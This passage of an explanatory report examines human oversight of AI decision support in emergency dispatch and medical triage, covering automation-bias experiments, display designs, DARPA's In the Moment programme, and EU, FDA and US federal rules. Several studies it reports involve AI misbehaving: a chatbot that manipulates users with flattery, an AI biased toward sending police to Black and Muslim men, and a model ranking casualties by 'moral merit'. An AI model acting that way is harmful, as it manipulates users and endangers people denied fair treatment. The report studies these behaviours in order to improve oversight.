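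The surgeon had noticed the ethical issue, but the researchers had no way to credit this because they had settled on a correct answer for every decision. Few doctors seem to ask for information that would reveal a system's values. When Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 doctors before designing the displays, 17 wanted to see the recommended treatment and only three wanted details of how the model was developed.

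Some clinicians regarded the summary of information as more objective than a recommendation. But someone has to choose what goes into a summary, and people may question a summary less than a recommendation. The researchers suggest that displays should also show what is missing. For the dizzy man in Seattle, the display could include a line saying that nobody has asked whether he is alone.

The AI can also report what it has detected without saying what to do. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose whether to send medical help or the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought he might become violent. The researchers varied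 the men's race and religion at random, and biased one version of the AI towards sending the police to Black and Muslim men.

When the biased AI recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were about 1.5 times as high for Black men as for white men, and for Muslim men as for others. Without AI, clinicians had shown no significant bias. When the biased AI only flagged calls for risk of violence, there was no significant disparity. A biased recommendation to call the police multiplied the odds that a clinician would do so by 2.8, while a biased flag did not raise them at all. Clinicians still responded to flags from an unbiased AI, so they weren't simply ignoring flags.

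The evidence that flags are less influential is stronger than the evidence that they remove bias, because the estimates of racial disparity under the two designs overlap. Participants also had no deadline. Still, the design is promising because it takes no extra time to read and separates an estimate from an action. A dispatcher who sees "Estimated risk of serious illness: 3%" instead of "Consider nurse line" still has to make the ethical choice of whether 3% is low enough to send the caller to the nurse line.

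### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing makes overseers think before they can see or accept a recommendation. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting substitute. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to press a button to get it. Others saw the advice and an explanation immediately.

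When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing groups chose the same wrong ingredient as the AI 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice immediately. But the difference was small and not significant for matching the AI's complete answer, including the substitute (26% against 30%). On these questions, people in the forcing groups found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the advice immediately and 49% for people with no AI, so forcing only partly prevented the loss of accuracy.

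Across all questions, forcing did not make people more accurate. One reason is that it also makes people less willing to follow correct advice, as Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In an emergency service whose AI is usually right, this reluctance could cancel out the benefit of forcing.

The delay from answering before seeing the AI's advice matters more under time pressure. In the experiment with sick aliens, answering first made people under timers less likely to copy bad advice, but it took them 14 seconds longer per patient. An exploratory analysis by Swaroop and colleagues of participants who received a mixture of designs suggests that this helped only some of them. Among people who tended to copy bad advice, answering first raised accuracy on hard questions from 55% to 70%. It did not help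 them on easy questions, and it hardly helped people who were already sceptical.

Some forms of cognitive forcing don't make people wait. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave people only part of the explanation for a suggestion, so that they had to work out the rest. They report that this reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions in tasks such as finding the shortest path through a network. But a dispatcher listening to a frightened caller may have little attention left for filling in gaps.

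Forcing may also do little about bias. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies in which forcing failed to reduce the effect of biased AI advice. This is not surprising, since thinking harder about one call won't reveal a pattern of bias across many calls.

These experiments also did not measure moral awareness. A dispatcher who has to decide before seeing the prompt may think about the man's symptoms without considering who else needs the ambulance. Decision support that forces people to think therefore also needs a way to direct their attention to the ethical choice.

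### When a pause is worth the delay

Suppose that a dispatcher receives 100 prompts in an evening, that four are wrong, and that following a wrong prompt does 100 units of harm on average. Suppose also that deciding first takes an extra 14 seconds and reduces the chance of following a wrong prompt by 15 percentage points, as it did with the aliens. Requiring the dispatcher to decide first every time would prevent an average of 4 × 0.15 = 0.6 errors, or 60 units of harm, but add 1,400 seconds of delay. If each second of delay does 0.1 units of harm to the people waiting, the policy does 140 units of harm to prevent 60.

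Now suppose the service can identify ten prompts that are more likely to be wrong, and these include two of the four errors. Pausing only for those ten would prevent 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 errors, or 30 units of harm, while the 140 seconds of delay would cause 14 units. Pausing for the other 90 as well would prevent another 30 units of harm but cause another 126.

As with asking extra questions, the result depends on how busy the service is, so a fixed pause would be a poor design. If each second of delay did only 0.01 units of harm, pausing for every prompt would cause 14 units of harm and prevent 60.

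It also depends on finding the right ten prompts. A model's uncertainty is one guide, but it only helps to find factual errors. A model can estimate with high confidence that a caller's risk is 3%, and people can still disagree about whether to send an ambulance. To find ethically difficult cases, a service would have to look for those where the answer depends on values.

### Reasons for and against each option

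Tim Miller proposed a design called evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system helps people narrow down the possibilities, then gives evidence for and against the ones they want to examine. It does not have to recommend anything. A doctor who suspects a stroke, for example, could ask for the evidence for and against that diagnosis.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested the idea with 375 people in Germany. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that each earned more than the median income. The Brier score measures the accuracy of these estimates as the average squared gap between the estimated probability and the outcome. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

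| What participants saw | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41.3 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 51.7 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but people with access to evidence took at least ten seconds longer than those who had only a recommendation or no AI. In the evaluative AI group, 57 of 91 people opened the evidence on both sides every time.

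*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reported better results. Compared with a recommendation, their version improved accuracy and reduced reliance on the AI, though people became slightly more likely to reject good advice. According to Kornowicz, it did not slow people down either. Participants in the 2024 study sorted houses into price bands using only six features, and they saw some of the evidence from the start. Evidence may help more when there is less of it and people don't have to ask for it.

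Kornowicz also asked participants to describe how they had reached their estimates. People without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 of the facts they had read, and those with evaluative AI mentioned 1.6. The other AI groups also mentioned fewer facts than people without AI. Some people in the AI groups may have written about the AI instead. But if AI support reduces how many things people consider, a display meant to broaden their thinking could narrow it to whatever the designers included.

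Both experiments were about facts, and neither tested whether people noticed an ethical issue. Designers could adapt the format to ethical choices. For the ventilator, the screen could show that patient A is more likely to survive and that patient B would gain more expected years of life. A doctor would then see that the ranking depends on which of these matters more. The screen would also need to let the doctor choose either patient, since Faas and colleagues found that people left with only one option felt less responsible.

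### Showing who waits and which values conflict

A display could also show who loses priority. Seattle's prompt might read, "About 3 in 100 similar callers are seriously ill. Nurse-line ambulances have no time limit." People read about four words a second, so a dispatcher would need roughly four seconds to read these 15 words, and probably longer with a caller talking. Four seconds is less than the delay from deciding first, and the message contains the two facts the dispatcher is least likely to know.

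However, that wording mentions the risk of diverting the caller but not the risk of sending an ambulance, so it might persuade dispatchers to send too many. A fairer version would also show how many ambulances are left in the area. Even then, that number may affect dispatchers less than the caller's voice, because Jones's theory predicts that people respond less to harm that is uncertain and spread across strangers. Extra information can also be hard to use in a hurry, as Tatasciore and Loft's experiment suggested.

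Showing the AI's uncertainty is a more common proposal. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, one group saw the AI's confidence level whenever it was low. Their results did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only an explanation. An uncertainty display could even hide the ethical choice of how much risk to accept. "95% confident" may sound like confidence that the caller can safely wait, but it means only that the model estimates a 95% probability that the risk is below the service's threshold.

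The software would show an ethical flag only when two defensible rules led to different recommendations. For the ventilator, it would rank the patients once by lives saved and once by years of life saved. If patient B came first both times, the doctor would see an ordinary recommendation. If the rankings differed, the screen would show both rules and the patient ranked first under each. For 911 calls, the software could compare the thresholds for ratios of 99 to 1 and 19 to 1, and flag only callers whose risk was between 1% and 5%.

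This would direct attention to cases where values determine the outcome, so it could also help a service choose when to require a pause. But someone still has to decide which rules to compare. With ratios from 9 to 1 up to 999 to 1, the flag would cover every caller with a risk between 0.1% and 10%, which could be a large share of all calls, while ratios from 49 to 1 up to 99 to 1 would limit it to those between 1% and 2%. The software would never flag a conflict with a rule its designers had left out, such as giving everyone an equal chance.

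A flag could also cause delay by revealing a hard choice to someone who then cannot make it. The research on decision inertia suggests this is a real risk when every option is bad. The service would need to tell staff what to do if they cannot decide in time.

*AI Watchdog* tested a different kind of warning, and its experiment shows why researchers should measure noticing separately from behaviour. 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative techniques such as flattery. For some of them, a second program gave a warning when it detected manipulation. People who could dismiss the warning followed the chatbot's steering 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for those who got no warning. Only 13% of them chose a more expensive hotel with worse ratings, compared with half of those who got no warning.

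Yet the warning did not make people significantly more likely to flag manipulation themselves or to report afterwards that they had been aware of it. Across all groups, 80% never flagged anything. People who had to write a response to the warning had a compliance rate of 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the rate with no warning or with the simpler warning. Each group had only 30 people, and nothing real was at stake, so the study could have missed smaller effects.

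If an ethical flag worked in the same way, dispatchers might send more ambulances without thinking about who bears the risk. That could still help callers if the flag was right. But dispatchers would be relying on software in another way, which would not protect callers when the flag was missing or wrong.

### Alert fatigue

People who see too many warnings tend to stop paying attention to them, a problem known as alert fatigue. In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug safety alerts and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts. Many of those overrides were reasonable, because the alert did not matter for that patient. But doctors who get used to dismissing alerts may also dismiss one that does matter.

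An ethical flag could be especially prone to this, because a dispatcher who ignores a flag about who else needs the ambulance will rarely find out what happened to those people. A doctor who ignores a drug alert, by contrast, may learn of the mistake when the patient has a reaction. Without such feedback, dispatchers may soon see the flag as pointless. False alarms like those in the Copenhagen trial would make the problem worse.

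Cognitive forcing may have the same problem, because someone who has to enter an answer before seeing each recommendation may start entering the first thing that comes to mind. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that some researchers have found forcing can worsen automation bias. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, says researchers have mainly tested these methods within single sessions. A design that works for volunteers in a 20-minute session may not work for staff after months of night shifts.

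A service could limit fatigue by showing staff fewer flags and giving them the power to act on those they see. A flag about an unfair threshold is no use to a dispatcher who cannot change the threshold. The service could instead collect such cases and send them to managers who can change it, without taking up the dispatcher's time.

### In the Moment

In 2022, DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, launched In the Moment, a programme to build algorithms that people would trust with decisions that have no agreed right answer, such as whom to treat first when many are wounded. Researchers can't test these algorithms in the usual way, by comparing their answers with correct ones, so they measure how closely an algorithm matches a particular person whom others trust.

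Researchers first give experienced medics difficult scenarios and use their choices to estimate attributes, such as how willing the medics are to take risks. They then adjust an algorithm to have similar attributes. An alignment score measures how close the match is.

A simple version of such a score is 1 minus the difference between the rates at which a medic and an algorithm follow the written protocol. In an invented example, the medic follows it in 14 of 20 dilemmas (0.70), one algorithm in 13 (0.65) and another in 5 (0.25), so the algorithms score 0.95 and 0.55. But a third algorithm could follow the protocol in 14 dilemmas and get a perfect score while disagreeing with the medic in 12 of the 20, if the six dilemmas in which it broke the protocol were different from the medic's six. To rule this out, researchers would also have to compare the choices case by case.

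The programme also tests whether people would hand decisions over. Matt Turek, who managed it at the start, said triage professionals would see sets of decisions without knowing whether they came from an aligned algorithm, an unaligned one or a human, and then say which decision-maker they would delegate to. The source is hidden because many people distrust machines on moral questions, as the American cadets did, and might reject an algorithm's decisions for that reason alone.

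Still, a willingness to delegate is evidence of trust, which may or may not be deserved. If medics prefer an algorithm that shares their attributes, this suggests the alignment score captures something they care about. It doesn't show that the algorithm's decisions are ethically better, or that the medics would notice a wrong decision.

Two research projects show how to test and adjust an algorithm's values. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents triage scenarios for testing whether language models can make choices that are high or low in attributes such as fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", the idea that some people deserve treatment more than others. *ALIGN* (2025) describes software that steers a model towards such an attribute through the instructions it gives the model. In one example, a model with moral desert set to high had to choose between treating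 a thief and the person who had tried to stop the thief. It treated the second person first because that person had more "moral merit".

The value judgement in this example is unusually easy to see because the setting has a name and the model's output includes a reason. The example also shows why an algorithm must do more than match someone's values. Under the Geneva Conventions, only urgent medical reasons may determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. If a medic believed in treating the deserving first, an algorithm perfectly aligned with the medic's values would also break that rule.

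The first phase of In the Moment dealt with triage by small military units. The second deals with mass casualties and moves to delegating decisions to an algorithm without a human in the loop. Nobody is then left to notice the ethical choice in each recommendation, which the person who chose the algorithm's attributes has already made.

### Advice that shares the overseer's values

Aligning an AI with the values of the person who reviews each of its recommendations could weaken that review, because people tend to look less critically at advice they agree with. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when these matched their own judgement. The study was about clinical judgements, and it is uncertain whether shared values have the same effect. It would also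 be reasonable for an expert to trust advice more when it agrees with an independent opinion.

An overseer's agreement with an AI's recommendation is much less informative if the AI was built to copy that overseer. If a medic tends to forget casualties who cannot hear shouted instructions, an algorithm fitted to that medic's choices may neglect the same people, and the medic will see nothing odd in its recommendations. A colleague with different priorities, or an algorithm fitted to that colleague's choices, would be more likely to expose the omission.

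Researchers could test this by giving overseers two AI advisers, one that shares their values and one that does not, and planting the same ethical mistakes in the advice of both. If overseers caught fewer mistakes from the adviser that shared their values, a service might do better to use an AI that agrees with its overseers less whenever there is time for a review.

The main counterargument is that there is often no time. A medic with 50 casualties and a few seconds for each cannot examine the values behind every ranking, so someone has to settle those values beforehand. An algorithm that follows the medic's considered priorities may be better than one that follows a programmer's guess, and perhaps better than the medic's own choices in a panic. Before the emergency, the medic can also examine the algorithm's choices in practice cases and correct them.

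*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that a person should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an AI only if its values are very close to their own. This is true even when the AI is transparent and reasons perfectly. The proof concerns unlimited delegation, so it doesn't rule out delegating a narrow set of decisions to an imperfectly aligned system. A medic might let an algorithm decide the order in which to check casualties for severe bleeding, where most people's values would agree, but not whom to leave without treatment.

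## Rules set in advance, training and legal duties

A medic who sets an algorithm's priorities before casualties arrive makes the ethical decision under less pressure. Hospitals and emergency services can do the same without AI by writing rules in advance, giving the hardest decisions to people away from the bedside, or training commanders to check their reasoning before they act. Legislators and regulators have also placed duties on the organisations that make and use AI.

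### Taking the decision away from the bedside

Many American plans for rationing ventilators give the decision to a triage officer or a small team, so that doctors do not have to choose between their own patient and someone else's. Under a model policy that Douglas White and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh wrote in 2020, the treating doctors keep caring for their patients and pass clinical information to a triage officer, an experienced doctor who works with a nurse and an administrator. This team calculates each patient's priority score and decides who gets a ventilator. Later it reviews whether patients on ventilators are improving enough to keep them.

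Appeals have to be quick, so the policy limits them. Anyone who objects to a patient's initial priority can argue only that the team miscalculated the score or misused a tiebreaker, and the team then checks its arithmetic. An objection to taking a patient off a ventilator can go to a separate review committee, where three members decide by majority vote.

An appeal about a patient's initial priority would not have corrected SOFA's overestimate of Black patients' risk, because the points added by a misleading creatinine reading stay the same when the team rechecks the sum.

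Supporters expect triage officers to spare doctors distress and to treat patients more consistently. Evidence on whether they do is scarce because hospitals rarely had to ration ventilators formally. In 2020 Armand Antommaria and colleagues analysed 26 American hospital policies and found that only half required or recommended keeping those who directly care for a patient out of that patient's triage decision, and only two required hiding ethically irrelevant details from the decision-makers.

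In 2022 Catherine Butler and colleagues reported on 12 triage simulations in Washington State with 41 team members. The members found it hard to decide with limited information and to set aside a clinician's habit of putting the individual patient first. They clearly noticed the ethical choice, but the study did not compare them with treating doctors, who might have noticed it just as well.

Time and distance from an emergency do not guarantee good decisions either. In the early 1960s a committee in Seattle, most of whose members had no medical training, chose which patients with kidney failure would get dialysis. The members were in no hurry and knew they were making an ethical choice, since the people they rejected would die. In 1962 the journalist Shana Alexander reported in *Life* that they had considered things like income and church attendance, and critics thought they had judged badly.

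A triage team suits decisions that can wait an hour. A dispatch centre could not convene one for each 911 call, but it could ask a committee to set the threshold for its prompts and review a sample of diverted calls every month.

### What a fixed rule can hide

A rule written in advance lets staff act quickly and treat similar patients alike, and the public can see it and object. But the people who apply a rule may not notice that it settles an ethical question. The officials who wrote Massachusetts's plan knew they were deciding how much a short life expectancy should count against a patient, but a doctor who joins a hospital three years later and adds up the points may mistake them for medical facts.

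Rules are set in advance partly because a nurse who reconsidered the value of a year of life for every patient would be slow, and would treat patients differently depending on the nurse's mood. Problems arise when a patient's situation is one that nobody considered when writing the rule. Staff who know only the rule cannot tell that it no longer serves its purpose.

Services could reduce this risk by recording the reason for each rule next to it. A dispatch protocol might read: "We divert callers whose risk is below 5% because we treat a missed emergency as 19 times as bad as a needless ambulance. Do not divert callers who are alone and confused." Dispatchers would learn this in training, so it would take no time during a call. Some of them would probably object to the figure of 19, and managers would hear the objection before dispatchers used the rule on a real call.

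### Three checks before acting

Sabrina Cohen-Hatton, a British fire officer and psychologist, and her colleagues studied how commanders from six fire services made decisions by fitting them with helmet cameras at 33 real incidents. Official guidance told commanders to assess the situation, make a plan and then carry it out, but they mostly went straight from assessing to acting.

In 2015 Cohen-Hatton and Robert Honey tested training meant to change this. Some commanders had standard training based on the existing guidance. Others learned to ask three questions about any action they were considering: what they wanted it to achieve, what they expected to happen, and whether the benefit justified the risk. In the first experiment, the commanders dealt with a house fire, a road crash and a burning skip in a virtual environment. In the second, the researchers recreated these incidents on a training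 ground. In the third, commanders and their crews responded to a house fire with real flames.

In all three experiments, commanders with the new training were more likely to make explicit plans and to anticipate how the incident would develop. Cohen-Hatton has said that the checks do not slow commanders down, and British fire services have since built them into their national guidance. It is encouraging that the results held up under fairly realistic conditions. However, the researchers measured planning and anticipation rather than moral awareness, and a commander could make all three checks for one flooded district and still forget the other.

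No published study appears to have tested this training with AI advice. It could fit well, because the checks begin once there is a possible action, which could come from software as easily as from experience. A dispatcher who asked what a transfer to the nurse line was meant to achieve might realise that it was partly meant to keep an ambulance free for someone else.

The delay from checks could matter more for dispatchers than for fire commanders. Suppose each check takes five seconds, and use the earlier figures for a busy evening: 100 prompts, four of them wrong, 100 units of harm from following a wrong one and 0.1 units from each second of delay. The checks would then cause 500 × 0.1 = 50 units of harm. To offset that, they would have to prevent at least half an error over the evening, which means reducing the chance of following a wrong prompt by at least 12.5 percentage points. That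 is possible, but nobody has measured whether the checks achieve it.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate emergency calls, set priorities for dispatching emergency services, or triage emergency patients (Annex III, point 5(d)). Prompts like Seattle's would almost certainly fall under this point if a European city used them.

The city could not avoid this by pointing out that a dispatcher makes the final decision. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so it cannot take the system out of the high-risk class. A provider (the company that develops the system) can claim an exemption if the AI does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. But when several AI systems work together to influence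 a decision, the Commission would assess them as one, so translation software that fed a triage model would probably count as part of the triage system.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limits, "to remain aware" of automation bias, to interpret the system's output, to ignore or reverse it, and to stop the system. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act has no such rule for emergency triage.

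Awareness of automation bias may do little to prevent it. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias, and that experts are prone to it too. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argued in 2025 that the EU's AI Act puts the duty to raise awareness mainly on providers, although the bias also depends on how an organisation arranges the work. For example, a software company can warn dispatchers about the bias, but only the dispatch centre decides how many calls each of them handles in an hour.

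Article 14 also does not explicitly require anyone to tell overseers which value judgements a recommendation contains, such as where to set a threshold. A court might count the threshold among the limits that an overseer must understand, but the text leaves this open.

The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Before using the system, a public emergency service must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Seattle did not hold a review of this kind. Each member state decides how far it can fine its public bodies for breaking the rules.

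As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the duties for systems listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the duties start can get a further grace period.

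The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the heavy burden of compliance partly to delays in preparing technical standards. The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff, so organisations that previously had to ensure staff knew enough about AI now only have to take measures to support that knowledge. Deployers' separate duty to choose trained overseers for high-risk systems is more relevant to dispatchers.

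### The FDA and time-critical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software that helps to diagnose or treat patients as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software for health professionals if it meets four criteria. Under Criterion 3, the software must support the professional's judgement, not direct it. Under Criterion 4, the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

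Under the FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software for urgent decisions fails Criterion 4 because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Examples include software that recommends whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre and software that sounds an alarm for sepsis. The FDA regulates software that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease over the next 24 hours, but may not regulate software that estimates the long-term risk.

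The guidance replaced a 2022 version, which staff presented at FDA's webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). Both versions reach the same result for emergencies, but in different ways.

| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Software for time-critical decisions | Fails Criteria 3 and 4 | Fails Criterion 4 |
| Software that gives a single recommendation | Fails Criterion 3, so it is a device | Still fails Criterion 3, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
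| Time-critical software that gives a single recommendation | A device | A device, because it fails Criterion 4 and so cannot benefit from the new leniency |

At FDA's March meeting for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), staff confirmed that they now consider urgency only under Criterion 4. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency's overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed and that it is still unclear when a decision counts as time-critical. A triage nurse using the same software may have ten seconds for one patient and ten minutes for the next.

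People can still use software that fails the criterion, but the FDA can regulate it as a device and may require evidence that it is safe and effective before the company sells it. This is a sensible response to time pressure, because if the person using the software cannot check its recommendation, somebody else should check the software beforehand. However, evidence of accuracy would not determine which threshold to use.

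The FDA also states as fact that automation bias increases when a situation requires urgent action, citing one 2004 conference paper. Later experiments, including the two by Swaroop and colleagues, have produced less consistent results. The FDA's conclusion does not really depend on this claim, because a doctor needs time to review a recommendation with or without the bias.

None of the examples in the guidance mentions 911 calls, so it is unclear how the guidance applies to them. The exemption covers only software for professionals with a licence, registration or certificate to administer health care, and a dispatcher may not have one. But a company might argue that a prompt for the nurse line only helps to manage ambulances and is not a medical device at all.

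### Rules for federal agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets separate rules for AI that federal agencies use themselves. Its memorandum of April 2025 defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. It lists several uses that are presumed to be high-impact, including safety-critical functions of emergency services. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their likely effects, monitor them, train their operators, provide suitable human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and must stop using a system that doesn't meet these requirements unless a senior official grants a waiver.

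The memorandum could cover triage software in a veterans' hospital or a system the federal disaster agency uses to rank requests for help. It does not bind cities, counties or private ambulance companies, which answer most 911 calls. An appeal is also of limited use in an emergency. A family waiting for a rescue boat needs the decision changed within minutes, so the testing beforehand matters more to them.

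### Can a dispatcher with seconds to decide be an effective overseer?

The AI Act requires effective oversight but does not define it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) proposed a definition based on the aim of reducing risk. Under their definition, an overseer needs causal power (the ability to make a real difference), enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The researchers argue that the first three make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

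A dispatcher who can ignore a prompt has causal power over that call, at least while an ambulance is available. This power is partial, because the dispatcher cannot change the threshold or shorten the wait for an ambulance that the nurse line orders. A very short deadline can remove even this power, as in Sterz and colleagues' example of an override button that is available for only a split second.

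Overseers who decide quickly can still have enough self-control for effective oversight. If someone overseeing a factory robot sees that it is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex, the researchers count that as a real decision. But the danger from the robot is visible, and stopping it is almost always right. A dispatcher cannot see the danger of a wrong diversion, and sending an ambulance to every caller would put other people at risk.

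Knowledge is therefore the hardest condition to meet in a few seconds. Overseers need to know only enough to reduce the risk, and a dispatcher can learn some of this before the shift, including the threshold, how often the prompts are wrong, which callers the software tends to misjudge, and what happens to people after a transfer, although Seattle does not track this. During a call, the dispatcher then only has to work out whether the caller is an exception.

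Intentions can also conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to hire the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness. Similarly, a dispatcher has to use the prompts to keep ambulances free while checking that the prompts do not put callers at risk. The AI Act barely addresses intentions, though the threat of penalties gives organisations a reason to encourage good ones.

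An effective overseer needs all four, so the weakest limits how many errors the overseer can correct. Suppose that when a prompt is wrong, a dispatcher has the power to correct it 95% of the time, knows enough to recognise the mistake 40% of the time, and has the necessary self-control and intentions 90% of the time each. If these are independent, the dispatcher will correct 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 31% of wrong prompts. Making the other three perfect would raise this only to 40%, while doubling the chance of recognising the mistake to 80% would raise it to 62%.

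By this standard, a dispatcher with seconds to decide could oversee an alert like Copenhagen's, which calls for a quick and almost harmless check of the patient's breathing. The same dispatcher could oversee a diversion prompt only if the service had done much of the oversight work in advance. The legal duty falls on the provider and the deployer, so a service that relied on its dispatchers alone to catch errors, including bias that shows only across many calls, would struggle to show that its oversight was effective. European courts have not yet decided how much oversight is enough.

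### Testing whether oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists and experiments as ways for inspectors to check compliance. A checklist might ask whether overseers have been told about automation bias, whether they have had training and whether there is a stop button. It costs little, but a service could meet every requirement on the list even if its dispatchers never caught a mistake. In an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed and corrected bad outputs. An experiment gives much better evidence, but it needs expert staff, its results may not apply to another control room, and it may need repeating after every update.

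Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by requiring an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That rule seems too lenient for emergency triage, because it wouldn't require an experiment in the most worrying case, a service whose checklist looks perfect.

How much work the experiment takes depends a lot on where it is run. To detect with reasonable confidence that dispatchers catch 80% of wrong prompts with one display and only 60% with another, researchers would need about 82 wrong prompts for each display. If 4% of live prompts are wrong, that means following up about 2,050 real calls per display. In a simulation, researchers could plant all 82 mistakes without putting anyone at risk. But dispatchers who meet a mistake every few minutes may become more alert than they are at work, so the planted mistakes would have to be rare enough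 to surprise them.

An experiment like this still needs an agreed list of mistakes. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so testers may disagree about which outputs an overseer should have caught. They warn that without clear standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could always argue afterwards that it had done its best. Testers could avoid part of this problem by measuring whether dispatchers notice who bears the risk, which does not require agreement on the right decision.

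### Who takes the blame

In 2021, Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe. He also argued that they shift responsibility from the agencies and companies behind a system to the staff who use it, making those staff a "moral crumple zone" that absorbs blame for the system's failures.

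The AI Act partly addresses this criticism by placing its duties on providers and deployers. It does not stop an employer from disciplining a dispatcher who followed a bad prompt, or a newspaper from naming them. Faas and colleagues argue that oversight based on pseudo-choices should not satisfy the Act. If courts agreed, an organisation could not comply by giving someone a choice that makes no difference.

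Paperwork can also shift blame. Sterz and colleagues note that overseers who have to file a report only when they override the system may accept a recommendation they doubt because they fear they could not justify rejecting it. A dispatch centre could reduce this effect by also asking dispatchers to give reasons for a random sample of the recommendations they accepted.

Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that people can oversee it, before they rely on that oversight. Sterz and colleagues agree that the evidence on oversight is mixed, but they argue against dismissing oversight before it is clear what effective oversight requires. For an emergency service, both positions support testing whether dispatchers catch the software's wrong prompts before it goes live, and delaying the launch if they miss too many.
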